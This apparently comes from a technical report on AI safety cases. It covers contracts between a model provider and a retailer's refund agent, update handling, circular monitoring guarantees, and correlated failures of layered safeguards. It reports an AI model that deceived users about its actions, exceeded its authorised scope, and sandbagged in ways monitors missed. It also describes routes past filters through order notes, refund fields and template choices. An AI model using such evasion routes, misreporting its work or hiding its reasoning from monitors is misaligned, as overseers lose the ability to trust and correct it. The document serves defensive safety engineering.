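OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a tension between OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model to date and Astra being harder to monitor. The update helped integrators that relied on refusals but removed a guarantee for those whose staff relied on reading the model's reasoning. A more capable model can also break a contract, since a sandbox may be able to contain only models below a certain ability.

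In September 2026, less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of the next update, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model's behaviour had regressed from its predecessor's in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within its authorised scope. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

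Astra had been better than Sol at staying within scope, but that improvement did not continue in the next version. If the agent became worse at staying within scope, the retailer would have to re-argue its claim about unauthorised payments. More deception would undermine any check that relies on the agent's own account, such as a note telling staff that it has not issued a refund. A daily budget in the payment software would still hold because it does not depend on what the agent reports.

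OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model. Developers could then reuse records of the base model's training data in the next safety case, but they would have to measure the new model's behaviour again. The interview gives no figures, so integrators cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have crossed their own limits. OpenAI caught these regressions because it had tests for both properties, and a regression in an untested property could have reached customers.

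Testing more properties makes false alarms more likely. If a provider runs 30 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an update that changes nothing will still fail at least one test 79% of the time. The provider can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence before counting any one test as failed. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% and still have an 80% chance of detecting a given deterioration, the provider needs about twice as many trials per test.

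### Safety cases that change with the system

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers revise as the system changes, using software that automates part of the work. Lee and colleagues explain that this approach ties claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. The retailer might track the share of refunds that staff later judge to be wrong, and reopen its claim about wrong payments when that share passes a limit. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a template for arguments about cyber capabilities.

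Lee and colleagues offer a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. It has three main supports:

- The developer followed a set procedure for changes, including a way to return to the old version.
- The new version shows no statistically significant deterioration on safety benchmarks.
- The live indicators stay within limits that the developer set beforehand.

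This template is still a proposal. The paper's case study, on an AI system that scores bids for government contracts, uses a different one.

The second support is weaker than it sounds, because a small test can easily miss a real deterioration. It would be better to require evidence that any increase is small. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the failure rates and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable increase, the developer should show with 95% confidence that

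$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} < \delta.$$

This rule still allows slow decline if developers compare each version only with the previous one. If $\delta$ is half a percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together add almost five points. The contract should therefore also set a fixed limit that no version may exceed.

### An automated release gate

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a framework that automates more of this work. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record of the property's name, a description, the measure, the measured value, the evidence, and the conditions under which the value holds. The evidence includes a fingerprint of the tested file, so a changed file no longer matches its old record. When a part changes, the software follows the recorded links to every claim that depends on it and rechecks only those. A release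 gate then compares the results with a written policy and blocks the new version if it falls short.

Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and its owner adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates the new accuracy without retesting:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92.$$

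That figure is right for users only if their questions draw on all the documents equally. If the new documents describe this season's products, most answers may come from the less accurate part.

The checks continue after release. In the example, a monitoring service samples 1,000 answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy calls for an alert at 3% and an automatic return to the previous version above 4%. But Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had begun asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version is unlikely to cover those topics any better, so returning to it would probably not fix the problem.

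Live sampling also works badly for rare failures such as wrong payments, because a sample of 1,000 conversations is too small to show that their rate has doubled. A more basic weakness is that the software checks only the links someone recorded. If nobody had listed Concorde's fuel tanks as depending on its tyres, the software would still mark the old claim about the tanks as valid after a change of tyre.

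Zhao's abstract mentions a prototype, but the paper contains only this illustrative chatbot and no test results, so it doesn't show how often the gate would block a safe update or pass a dangerous one. Zhao also proposes requiring a signed expert review for matters that software cannot measure, such as whether a system respects people's values.

Developers already use some of the simpler pieces. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which is a sensible way to keep old weaknesses from returning. By OpenAI's account, however, researchers raised concerns and the company decided not to release the model, rather than software blocking the release.

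### Using one model's evidence for another

Retesting everything would be wasteful if a new model is very similar to one the provider has already assessed. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, allows less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and defines when a model qualifies. Providers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks.

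The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. Models on the market before the Code was published are exempt from both requirements. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

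The new model has three conditions of its own:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, for example in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

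The safety margin should be wider when the comparison is uncertain. A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also does not need to send the AI Office a new report every six months.

The shortcut mainly helps with smaller models. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. A successor is usually more capable than its predecessor, so it would often fail the condition on benchmark scores.

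GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the condition on other differences is needed. Capability benchmarks might not have revealed that the model was more deceptive. Once OpenAI knew this, it could not have ignored the difference when judging the risk of losing control of the model. But the condition covers only known differences, so a provider still has to test behaviour before it can honestly claim that two models are similar.

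If the reference model loses its status, for example because of newly discovered risks, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. An integrator whose safeguards claim expires after a month cannot wait that long, so its contract should require the provider to report the loss immediately.

### What each change reopens

The Code also lists events that require a provider to update its report, such as new training, new tools, changed uses, serious incidents, and discoveries that cast doubt on earlier tests. In a modular safety case, changes like these reopen some claims and leave others standing:

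| Change | Claims it reopens | Claims that usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All test results for the old weights, including inability, behaviour and monitorability; the sandbox's guarantee; any filter that reads the model's internal activity | Refund limits in the payment software; how quickly staff respond |
| New classifier | The effort needed to evade the safeguards; how many harmless requests they block | What the unprotected model can do; refund limits |
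| New tool | The agent's behaviour; the list of permitted actions and their effects; inability, if the tool supplies missing knowledge or skill | Records of training data; how long a banned user takes to return |
| New user group | Failure rates for the old users' messages; assumptions about attackers' skills, budgets and accounts | What the model can do; the most that one incident can cost |
| Newly published attack | The effort needed to evade the safeguards; resistance to hidden instructions; inability, if the attack brings out more of the model's ability | Refund limits; records of training data |

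The right-hand column has exceptions. A much stronger model might break into the payment software, and a new tool might pay out money by a route the limits do not cover. Someone has to check whether the update could affect a claim in ways like these before declaring that the claim still stands. Training by the integrator counts as a new model version because it changes the weights.

If a provider retrains its filters every day, no red team could repeat two months of testing on each new version. The contract should therefore guarantee the update procedure rather than each individual filter. For example, it could require every new filter to stop all previously known jailbreaks and block no more than a stated share of harmless messages, and require a red team to repeat the full test every month. The provider could then respond quickly to a newly published attack. Waiting for a complete new argument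 would leave users with a filter that has a publicly known weakness.

### Silent updates and pinned versions

None of this helps an integrator that does not know anything has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that providers may update a proprietary model without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. The Code of Practice does not solve this problem for the retailer. Providers send their reports to the AI Office. The reports concern systemic risks, so a change that made the model grant refunds more freely would not require a new one.

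The retailer can partly address this by pinning the version, which means its software requests release 4.1 of Model M by its exact name instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to its newest model. The retailer can then test release 4.2 while customers keep using 4.1. It might send copies of real messages to 4.2 and record which refunds the new version would have made, without paying them. This would reveal many changes in the model's decisions, but not how customers would react to its replies.

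Pinning holds constant only what the provider includes in the version. The filters may still change, and so may the provider's treatment of a particular account. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so a security firm could see the agent's behaviour change suddenly without a new release. A pinned model also keeps its old weaknesses, and the retailer will have to switch quickly if the provider withdraws it at short notice. The contract should therefore include a notice period and a time when both versions are available.

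The retailer also cannot inspect the fingerprint of a model that runs on the provider's computers, so it has to detect changes by testing the agent's behavior. Suppose it tests the agent each night on 200 refund cases drawn at random from a large collection, and the agent normally gets 1% of them wrong. An alarm set to go off at six or more errors would give a false alarm about once every two months. If an unannounced update raised the error rate to 3%, the alarm would have a 56% chance of catching it on the first night and a 91% chance within three nights. The tests should run on a copy of the agent that cannot pay real refunds.

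## Fitting the contracts together: a worked example

Before the retailer puts its refund agent on the website, it wants to support two claims:

- The weapons claim is that no novice gets meaningful help from the agent towards a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Experts have set the limit at ten useful answers to the requests on list L per week of effort.
- The money claim is that wrong refunds cost the retailer no more than $4,000 before someone stops the agent.

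McGeorge and Glomsrud listed their ferry's contracts by component and gave the deployer its own row. The deployer promises only that the ferry has a valid route and a safe separation distance. The table below lists the contracts for the retailer's agent in the same way. Its clauses and figures are all invented, and it is a first draft with faults in it.

| Module and owner | Guarantees | Assumptions |
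|---|---|---|
| Model (provider) | G1: It refuses at least 99% of the requests on list L when a user asks directly. G2: It can help a novice only by the route to harm that list L covers, and it escaped from none of 100 practice sandboxes. G3: It does not hide its reasoning or hold back in tests. | A1: The weights are those of release 4.1. A2: The monitor would have caught the model hiding its reasoning. |
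| Safeguards (provider) | G4: A novice must spend at least a week evading the safeguards for every ten useful answers to list L. G5: The monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to hold back in tests. G6: The provider reports a new universal jailbreak within a day, and within a month repairs it or restricts access. | A3: The model refuses as it did in testing. A4: Text enters and leaves the model only as chat messages. A5: A banned person needs two days to return. A6: The model does not hide its reasoning. |
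| Scaffold and permissions (retailer) | G7: The agent pays at most $50 per refund and 20 refunds in any 60 minutes. G8: Every customer message and every reply passes through the provider's filters. G9: The payment software, not the agent, keeps the refund log and sounds the alarm. | A7: The payment company's tool pays the stated amount and does nothing else. A8: The model cannot break into the payment software. A9: Someone stops the agent within four hours of an alarm. |
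| Deployment (retailer) | G10: Every request carries a code for the visitor's browser session. G11: Staff read alerts from 9:00 to 18:00, Monday to Saturday. | A10: The provider reports new jailbreaks promptly. A11: The agent cannot alter the alerts. |

The money claim follows from the refund limits and the three assumptions in the same row:

$$G7 \wedge A7 \wedge A8 \wedge A9 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{loss after an alarm} \le \$4{,}000.$$

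The weapons claim follows from two of the provider's guarantees. The effort guarantee (G4) limits how fast a novice can collect answers, and the ability guarantee (G2) makes list L the right list to test. But G4 assumes that the model still refuses, that all text is chat and that bans work, so the weapons claim depends on all four modules.

### Looking for guarantors

For each assumption, the two firms look for a guarantee that discharges it, then check whether the guarantee could be true while the assumption is false.

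| Assumption | Guarantee offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A1: same weights | None | Fails, because the retailer has trained the model on 20,000 old chats |
| A2: the monitor would have caught the model | G5 | Circular |
| A3: the model refuses as tested | G1 | Fails along with A1 |
| A4: chat messages only | G8 | Fails, because the agent also reads and writes text through its tools |
| A5: two days to return | G10 | Fails, because a new browser window gives a banned person a new code |
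| A6: no hidden reasoning | G3 | Circular |
| A7: the tool pays the stated amount | The payment company's documentation | Holds if the retailer makes a test refund after every update |
| A8: the payment software is secure | G2 | Holds if that software is harder to break into than the practice sandboxes |
| A9: a stop within four hours | G11 | Fails at night and on Sundays |
| A10: prompt reports | G6 | Holds |
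| A11: unaltered alerts | G9 | Holds while A8 does |

These links can fail even when both firms keep their promises. The retailer's staff may read every alert during working hours, as promised, and still leave the agent running all Sunday. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore give each link its own module, alongside the modules for the guarantees. However, the check covers only assumptions that somebody wrote down. For example, the table does not cover a shopper who takes the agent's harmless answers to another company's model.

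### Repairs and what they cost

Fine-tuning on old chats weakens the safety argument most. It invalidates the provider's evidence about refusals, and also the effort guarantee, because the red team measured that effort on a model that still refused.

The provider could repeat its tests on the fine-tuned model. Ten red-teamers working for four weeks at $5,000 a week each would cost $200,000, and the tests would have to be repeated after the retailer's next round of training. The retailer could instead use release 4.1 unchanged and have the agent look up similar old chats as it answers. If the agent adds five chats of 1,000 tokens to each of its 100,000 monthly conversations, and the model runs four times per conversation, it will process 2 billion extra tokens a month, which cost $6,000 at $3 per million. The agent may sound less like the retailer's own staff. The retailer chooses this second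 option, which restores A1 and A3 but brings more outside text into the agent's context.

That text makes the gap in the filters more serious. A shopper could write a question about weapons in the delivery notes of an order and then type "please answer the question in my notes". The input filter would receive only the harmless message. The agent could also put its answer in the "reason" field of a one-cent refund, and the shop emails the text of that field to the customer without passing it through the output filter. Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones, and testing only the chat does not meet that requirement here.

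To fix this, the retailer also sends tool results, old chats and tool calls through the filters, and replaces the "reason" field with a menu of ten options. The provider then repeats its red-team test with the tools connected. This costs about as much as the test the retailer has just avoided, although other customers with similar agents could use the result too. The extra filtering also takes computing power. As a rough guide, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own models takes about 20% of the computing that those models use, though this varies a lot. If the retailer pays $30,000 a month for its model, 20% would be $6,000. The filters will also inconvenience some honest customers, because an order for fertiliser or drain cleaner may set off a filter for dangerous chemicals.

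The bans work only if the provider can tell users apart, and all the retailer's visitors share one account. The retailer could let customers type freely only if they have an order at least two days old. A banned shopper would then have to buy something and wait. Since an attacker could prepare a dozen customer accounts at once, the retailer must also match payment cards and delivery addresses, and its staff should test the rule by trying to get around it. Visitors without such an order would choose from a menu. If 5% of the 50,000 monthly visitors telephoned instead, at $6 a call, the rule would cost $15,000 a month. It would also lock out some people who share a card or an address with someone the provider has banned.

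Nobody has promised to stop the agent at night. If the alarm sounds just as staff leave at 18:00 on Saturday, they will not read it until 9:00 on Monday, 39 hours later. By then the agent could have paid out $39,000, almost ten times the limit. AI developers may have similar gaps. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who searched leading developers' public documents for the owner of each control. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found one named role that can approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody named who would withdraw it. Developers may have assigned these jobs privately.

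OpenAI's Control Room system can halt further model output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Finding someone to give the order takes longer. To match OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, the retailer would need somebody on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 full-time jobs, or $189,000 a year at $45,000 each.

It would be cheaper to have the payment software stop refunds by itself one hour after an alarm, unless a named member of staff has cleared it. The loss after an alarm would then be at most $1,000. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends something similar for training runs, an alert that calls a person and can also pause the run automatically. The retailer should also pay refunds from an account that holds only $4,000, to limit losses from thefts too slow to set off the alarm,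 and staff should review the refunds before refilling the account. However, a false alarm on Saturday night would delay honest refunds until Monday, and a vandal could set off the alarm on purpose.

### When two assumptions support each other

The remaining fault lies entirely within the provider's half of the table. The provider promises that the model does not hide its reasoning, because the monitor would have caught it. It promises that the monitor works on the assumption that the model does not hide its reasoning. Written out with the labels from the table, this is

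$$A2 \Rightarrow G3, \qquad G3 \Rightarrow A6, \qquad A6 \Rightarrow G5, \qquad G5 \Rightarrow A2.$$

All four implications are true whether the four statements are all true or all false, so a model that hides its reasoning and a monitor that misses it would break neither contract.

Engineers sometimes use circular assumptions safely, but not all circular assumptions are safe. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes two components joined in a loop. Each assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. These contracts don't ensure that the values in the loop are positive, because if each component passes on its input unchanged, both satisfy their contracts even when the value going round is −1.

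The loop becomes safe if each component first sends out 1 and afterwards computes each output from the input it received one step earlier. Both outputs are then positive at the start, and if they are positive at one step, they must be positive at the next. Let $a(t)$ mean that all the assumptions hold at step $t$ and $g(t)$ that all the guarantees do. The argument is sound if

$$g(0) \wedge \dots \wedge g(t-1) \Rightarrow a(t), \qquad a(t) \Rightarrow g(t),$$

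and if something outside the loop establishes the first step. Backes and colleagues' software also puts the components in a fixed order. An assumption may then rely on guarantees from earlier time steps, or on current guarantees of components that come earlier in the order. They used it on the controls of a simulated NASA aircraft whose four flight computers check one another. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies the same idea to computer networks, but writes the time into each assumption and so needs no fixed order of components.

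A provider could also try to order its argument in time, but the argument may have no sound first step. A model that has hidden its reasoning since its first test leaves the same clean record as a model that has never hidden anything. More months of clean records would not help, because a monitor that misses the hiding now will probably keep missing it.

The step from one release to the next may also fail. Flight computers follow the same rules at every clock tick, whereas a new model may behave differently from the last. OpenAI's monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's covert underperformance but little of GPT-6 Astra's, so a guarantee established for Sol would have been false one release later.

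Worse, relying on a guarantee can make it false. If a provider rewards a model for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, the model may learn to write less revealing reasoning. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training not see the model's reasoning. The guarantee of positive numbers in the flight example doesn't have this problem, because a component there doesn't change when another component relies on it.

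This problem arises in a current review of OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that a team from Apollo Research will assess during four months inside the company:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
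- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use means little unless the claim about detection is true. If the evidence for detection were that nobody had seen any subversion, the argument would be circular. Apollo can avoid this by first assessing detection on separate evidence. It will have access to training data, records of changes made during training, and the monitoring systems.

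The provider of Model M could likewise instruct or train copies of the model to hide their reasoning, let the monitor read their actions as well as their reasoning, and count how many attempts it catches. A clean monitoring record would count as evidence only after the monitor had done well in this test. Even then, a copy that hides its reasoning on instruction may do so less skilfully than a model that has learned to do it unprompted. The provider could check the ability guarantee separately by training the model on correct answers. These tests would add work to every release, and if the monitor did as badly as OpenAI's did with Astra, the provider would have to withdraw G5.

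*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI also relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment in later stages. This order makes the argument less circular. However, OpenAI tests its research systems by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, and if those models held back, the sandboxes would look stronger than they are.

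### Money and words

After the repairs, the money claim rests mostly on permissions, which the retailer can check itself. It still depends on the provider for one assumption, that the model cannot break into the payment software, which leads back to the circular argument about hidden reasoning. The retailer can make that assumption easier to meet by sending the payment company only an order number and an amount, and by having it enforce the limits on its own computers.

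No comparable limit exists for the weapons claim, because the harm lies in the words. The agent needs permission to send replies, and that permission covers both an apology for a late parcel and instructions for a weapon. Software can tell them apart only by judging what the text means. The provider's filters do this, but they make mistakes, so the weapons claim still needs evidence from all four modules, and the provider has to renew its part every month.

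Failures are also harder to notice. Wrong refunds will eventually leave the retailer's accounts short, but the retailer loses nothing when the agent gives a shopper one useful answer about a virus, so it may never find out.

To turn the weapons claim into a claim about permissions, the retailer would have to give up free text. It might write 300 standard replies, with gaps for order numbers and amounts, and let the model choose among them. A determined shopper could still have the model spell out an answer through its choice of replies, but each choice carries only about eight bits of information. A page of text would therefore take hundreds of messages, and the retailer could limit how many a shopper can send. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a person.

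## Combining the guarantees into a risk estimate

The retailer and the provider can match every assumption with a guarantee and still not know how safe the agent is, because any guarantee may fail. A risk estimate combines the chances of failure into one figure for the whole system.

### One contract

A part can fail to deliver its guarantee $G$ because its assumption $A$ is false, or because the part breaks its promise while $A$ is true. Therefore

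$$P(\neg G) \le P(\neg A) + P(\neg G \mid A).$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the payment company will change its refund tool next year without telling the retailer, and a 1% chance that the retailer's checker will let through an oversized refund even though the tool works as documented. The chance of an oversized refund is then at most 3%. It may be lower, since the change could be harmless.

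If another module guarantees that the assumption holds, that module's chance of failure replaces the 2%, and the same step repeats along the chain. A doubt that several contracts share counts only once. In the first draft of the retailer's contracts, the refusal guarantee and the effort guarantee both depended on the weights being those of release 4.1, so a 2% doubt about the weights added 2% to the total, not 4%.

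The figures must also refer to the same period or event. The provider's guarantee that the model refuses 99% of certain requests is a rate per request, while the 2% for the payment tool is a chance per year. A model that refuses 99% of requests still answers about ten in a thousand, so over a year of attacks it will almost certainly answer some. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.98 would not give a meaningful probability. Someone first has to convert the rate into a yearly figure, as the uplift model does for the effort of evading safeguards.

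### All must hold, or one is enough

Some claims are true only if every module keeps its guarantee. Other claims rest on several safeguards against the same harm, which occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose three modules hold with probabilities of 99%, 98% and 97%, and, in a different system, three filters each miss 10% of attacks:

| How failures coincide | Chance that all three modules hold | Chance that all three filters miss |
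|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 0% |
| As often as chance predicts (independence) | 94.1% | 0.1% |
| As often as possible | 97% | 10% |

Correlated failures improve the result in the middle column, because failures that coincide affect fewer occasions. Dependence can change that result by at most three percentage points, but it can make the result in the last column a hundred times worse than it would be if the failures were independent.

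Even a little sharing matters. Suppose a tenth of each filter's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The common cause then accounts for 1% of attacks, and

$$0.01 + 0.99\left(\frac{0.09}{0.99}\right)^3 \approx 0.011,$$

so about 1.1% of attacks get through instead of 0.1%. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would lower this only to about 1.0%.

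Many safety cases contain both structures. The retailer can lose more than $4,000 in one incident only if the refund limits fail and the agent also draws more than $4,000 from the separate refund account. The limits depend on three conditions: the payment tool behaves as documented, the automatic stop works, and the model cannot break into the payment software. Suppose each condition has a 1% chance of failing in a year, so the chance that the limits fail is at most 3%. Suppose also that the chance of the agent drawing more than $4,000 from the account is 2%. If the two failures were independent, the combined risk would be at most 0.06%.

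But suppose a model that broke into the payment software could also refill the account. Half of the account's 2% risk then comes from the same break-in that defeats the limits, and the combined risk is about 1%. The second safeguard therefore cuts the risk by a factor of three rather than fifty. The retailer could reduce the risk further by having its bank control refills through a system that the payment software cannot reach.

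### Four formulas and a mistake

Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas for the chance that their robot design stays safe, which requires all three of its layers to meet their guarantees. Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the chances that the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees, and let $F_i$ be the event that layer $i$ fails. In their illustrative example, these chances are 95%, 90% and 92%, each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, and all three fail together in 0.4%.

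| Formula for $P(\text{safe})$ | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1: $\ge \max(0,\ p_U+p_O+p_F-2)$ | Each layer's success rate | 77.0% |
| B2: $\ge (\text{the sum in B1})+\sum_{i<j}P(F_i\cap F_j)$ | Also how often each pair fails together | 83.0% |
| B3: $=1-P(F_U\cup F_O\cup F_F)$ | Also how often all three fail together | 82.6% |
| B4: $=p_U\cdot p_{O\mid U}\cdot p_{F\mid OU}$ | Each later layer's success rate when the earlier ones hold | 85.7% |

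B1 is sound and needs no assumption about dependence. B2, however, is not a lower bound, and the mistake appears in both the main text and the appendix. If all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise, the robot is safe 90% of the time, but B2 gives

$$0.9+0.9+0.9-2+3(0.1)=1.$$

B1 subtracts a run once for every layer that fails in it, so it subtracts a run with three failures three times. The run should be subtracted only once, so it needs to be added back twice. B2 adds it back three times, once for each pair of failed layers. B2 is therefore an upper bound, exceeding the true chance of safety by exactly the chance that all three layers fail together. In the robot example, B2 is 83.0%, higher than B3's 82.6%.

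A correct lower bound adds back only two of the three pairs, preferably the two that fail together most often:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U+p_O+p_F-2+(\text{the two largest } P(F_i\cap F_j)).$$

A run with three failures is now correctly added back twice. A run with two failures is added back once or not at all, which is conservative. This bound gives 90% in the first example and 81% for the robot.

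B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree, but the robot example gives 82.6% and 85.7% because its inputs contradict each other. If the first two layers fail together in 2% of runs, the operational layer must hold in 91.6% of the runs where the user layer holds, but the calculation for B4 uses 94%. In this design, any single failure makes the robot unsafe, so more frequent joint failures at the same individual rates make it safer. Bensalem and colleagues warn that more frequent joint failures increase the true risk, which is true of backup filters but not of their own design.

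B4 is the most informative of the four if someone can measure its inputs. It accounts for the possibility that the user layer blocks exactly the plans that the operational layer would have mishandled. But no formula can compensate for one poor layer. If the operational layer's success rate fell to 75%, B1 would drop to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% would bring it back only to 73%.

### Why AI safeguards fail together

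People usually justify layered safeguards by multiplying the layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this rule, with the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a layer reduces risk depends on what it shares with the others.

The most obvious common cause of failure is using the same model for two jobs. If the retailer's model both issues and reviews refunds, a false story in the order notes that gets a refund issued will probably get it through review too. Another company's model may well share the weakness, and it would read the same order notes. An attacker can also look for one disguise, such as the "food flavoring" trick, that gets past both a model's refusal training and a filter. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that every safety technique depends on fallible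 people to write the code and on devices that can malfunction.

Layers can also fail together with nothing in common except the difficulty of their task. Suppose three unrelated filters each miss 2% of ordinary attacks and 82% of clever ones, and a tenth of attacks are clever. Each filter misses 10% overall. For any given kind of attack the filters fail independently, yet the chance that all three miss is

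$$0.9(0.02)^3 + 0.1(0.82)^3 \approx 0.055.$$

That is 55 times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the averages.

### What researchers have measured

Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to nearly every question they both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

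Voting doesn't remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer. These are tests of knowledge and forecasting, so they show that shared errors are common, but not how often two safety filters miss the same attack.

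Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured that more directly, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, of which a safeguard should have blocked 560. One safeguard was a set of fixed rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges:

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
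|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges in the table, $n = \ln 0.052/\ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge about 1.8 to 2.1. A retailer that already has a judge should therefore probably add fixed rules before paying for a second judge.

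A safeguard's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added to the system. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but a group of three judges would have caught all of those cases anyway. Switching between counting referrals to a human as catches and counting them as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, so a retailer with nobody to receive referrals would need the figures that count them as misses.

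The result for rules and judges has a major limitation because nobody was trying to beat the safeguards. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a collection they were not written for.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around two small, older open models and included attackers who adapt. They found that the layers did not fail independently. Much of the shared failure came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. Attacks on the assembled stack succeeded more often than predicted from tests of one layer at a time. The best single safeguard also did considerably worse against a second kind of attack.

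Testers usually tailor a separate attack to each layer. If they get a question about explosives past the first filter with one prompt and past the second with another, they learn that both filters are weak on explosives, but not whether a single prompt can get past both, as an attacker's prompt must. The provider should therefore base its guarantee about its safeguards on attacks against the complete system.

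### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so testers see few of them. Yang's 1.3% joint miss rate for the rules and one judge comes from seven cases out of 560, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. If three layers had a joint miss rate of 0.1%, testers would expect about half a case in a test of that size. They would then have almost no evidence for deciding whether the layers fail independently or share a weakness, even though that question matters most in this structure.

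The trials may also depend on one another, because each step of an agent's work builds on earlier steps. Testers sometimes measure a different model from the one they intended to test. When Yang requested one version of a judge, another version answered 50 of the 112 batches.

Attackers can change the rate at which attacks get through by changing their methods. In the three-filter example, 5.5% of all attacks get through, but someone who has learned to make only clever ones succeeds 55% of the time. The 5.5% figure applies to a particular mixture of attackers, and it becomes useless if a clever method appears on a public forum. The provider has no data to calculate the chance that a better attacker will turn up next year.

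No record exists for new kinds of harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Goemans and colleagues, who rely on monitoring after release to deal with new kinds of attack. If someone doubts that the monitoring would detect such an attack in time, the developer has to assess the risk of missing it, which again requires knowing what the attack would be like.

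### How much confidence the argument deserves

A developer's estimate of risk may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a prediction of sun tomorrow from a weather forecaster who has been right on 19 of 20 such occasions. That 95% success rate describes how far to trust the forecaster, which is separate from the prediction itself. Barrett and colleagues try to calculate a similar measure of confidence for a safety case, using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method.

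In this method, developers first make each step of the argument logically valid, then invite critics to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. Someone has to explicitly accept any remaining doubts before the developers give each basic claim a probability and combine the results.

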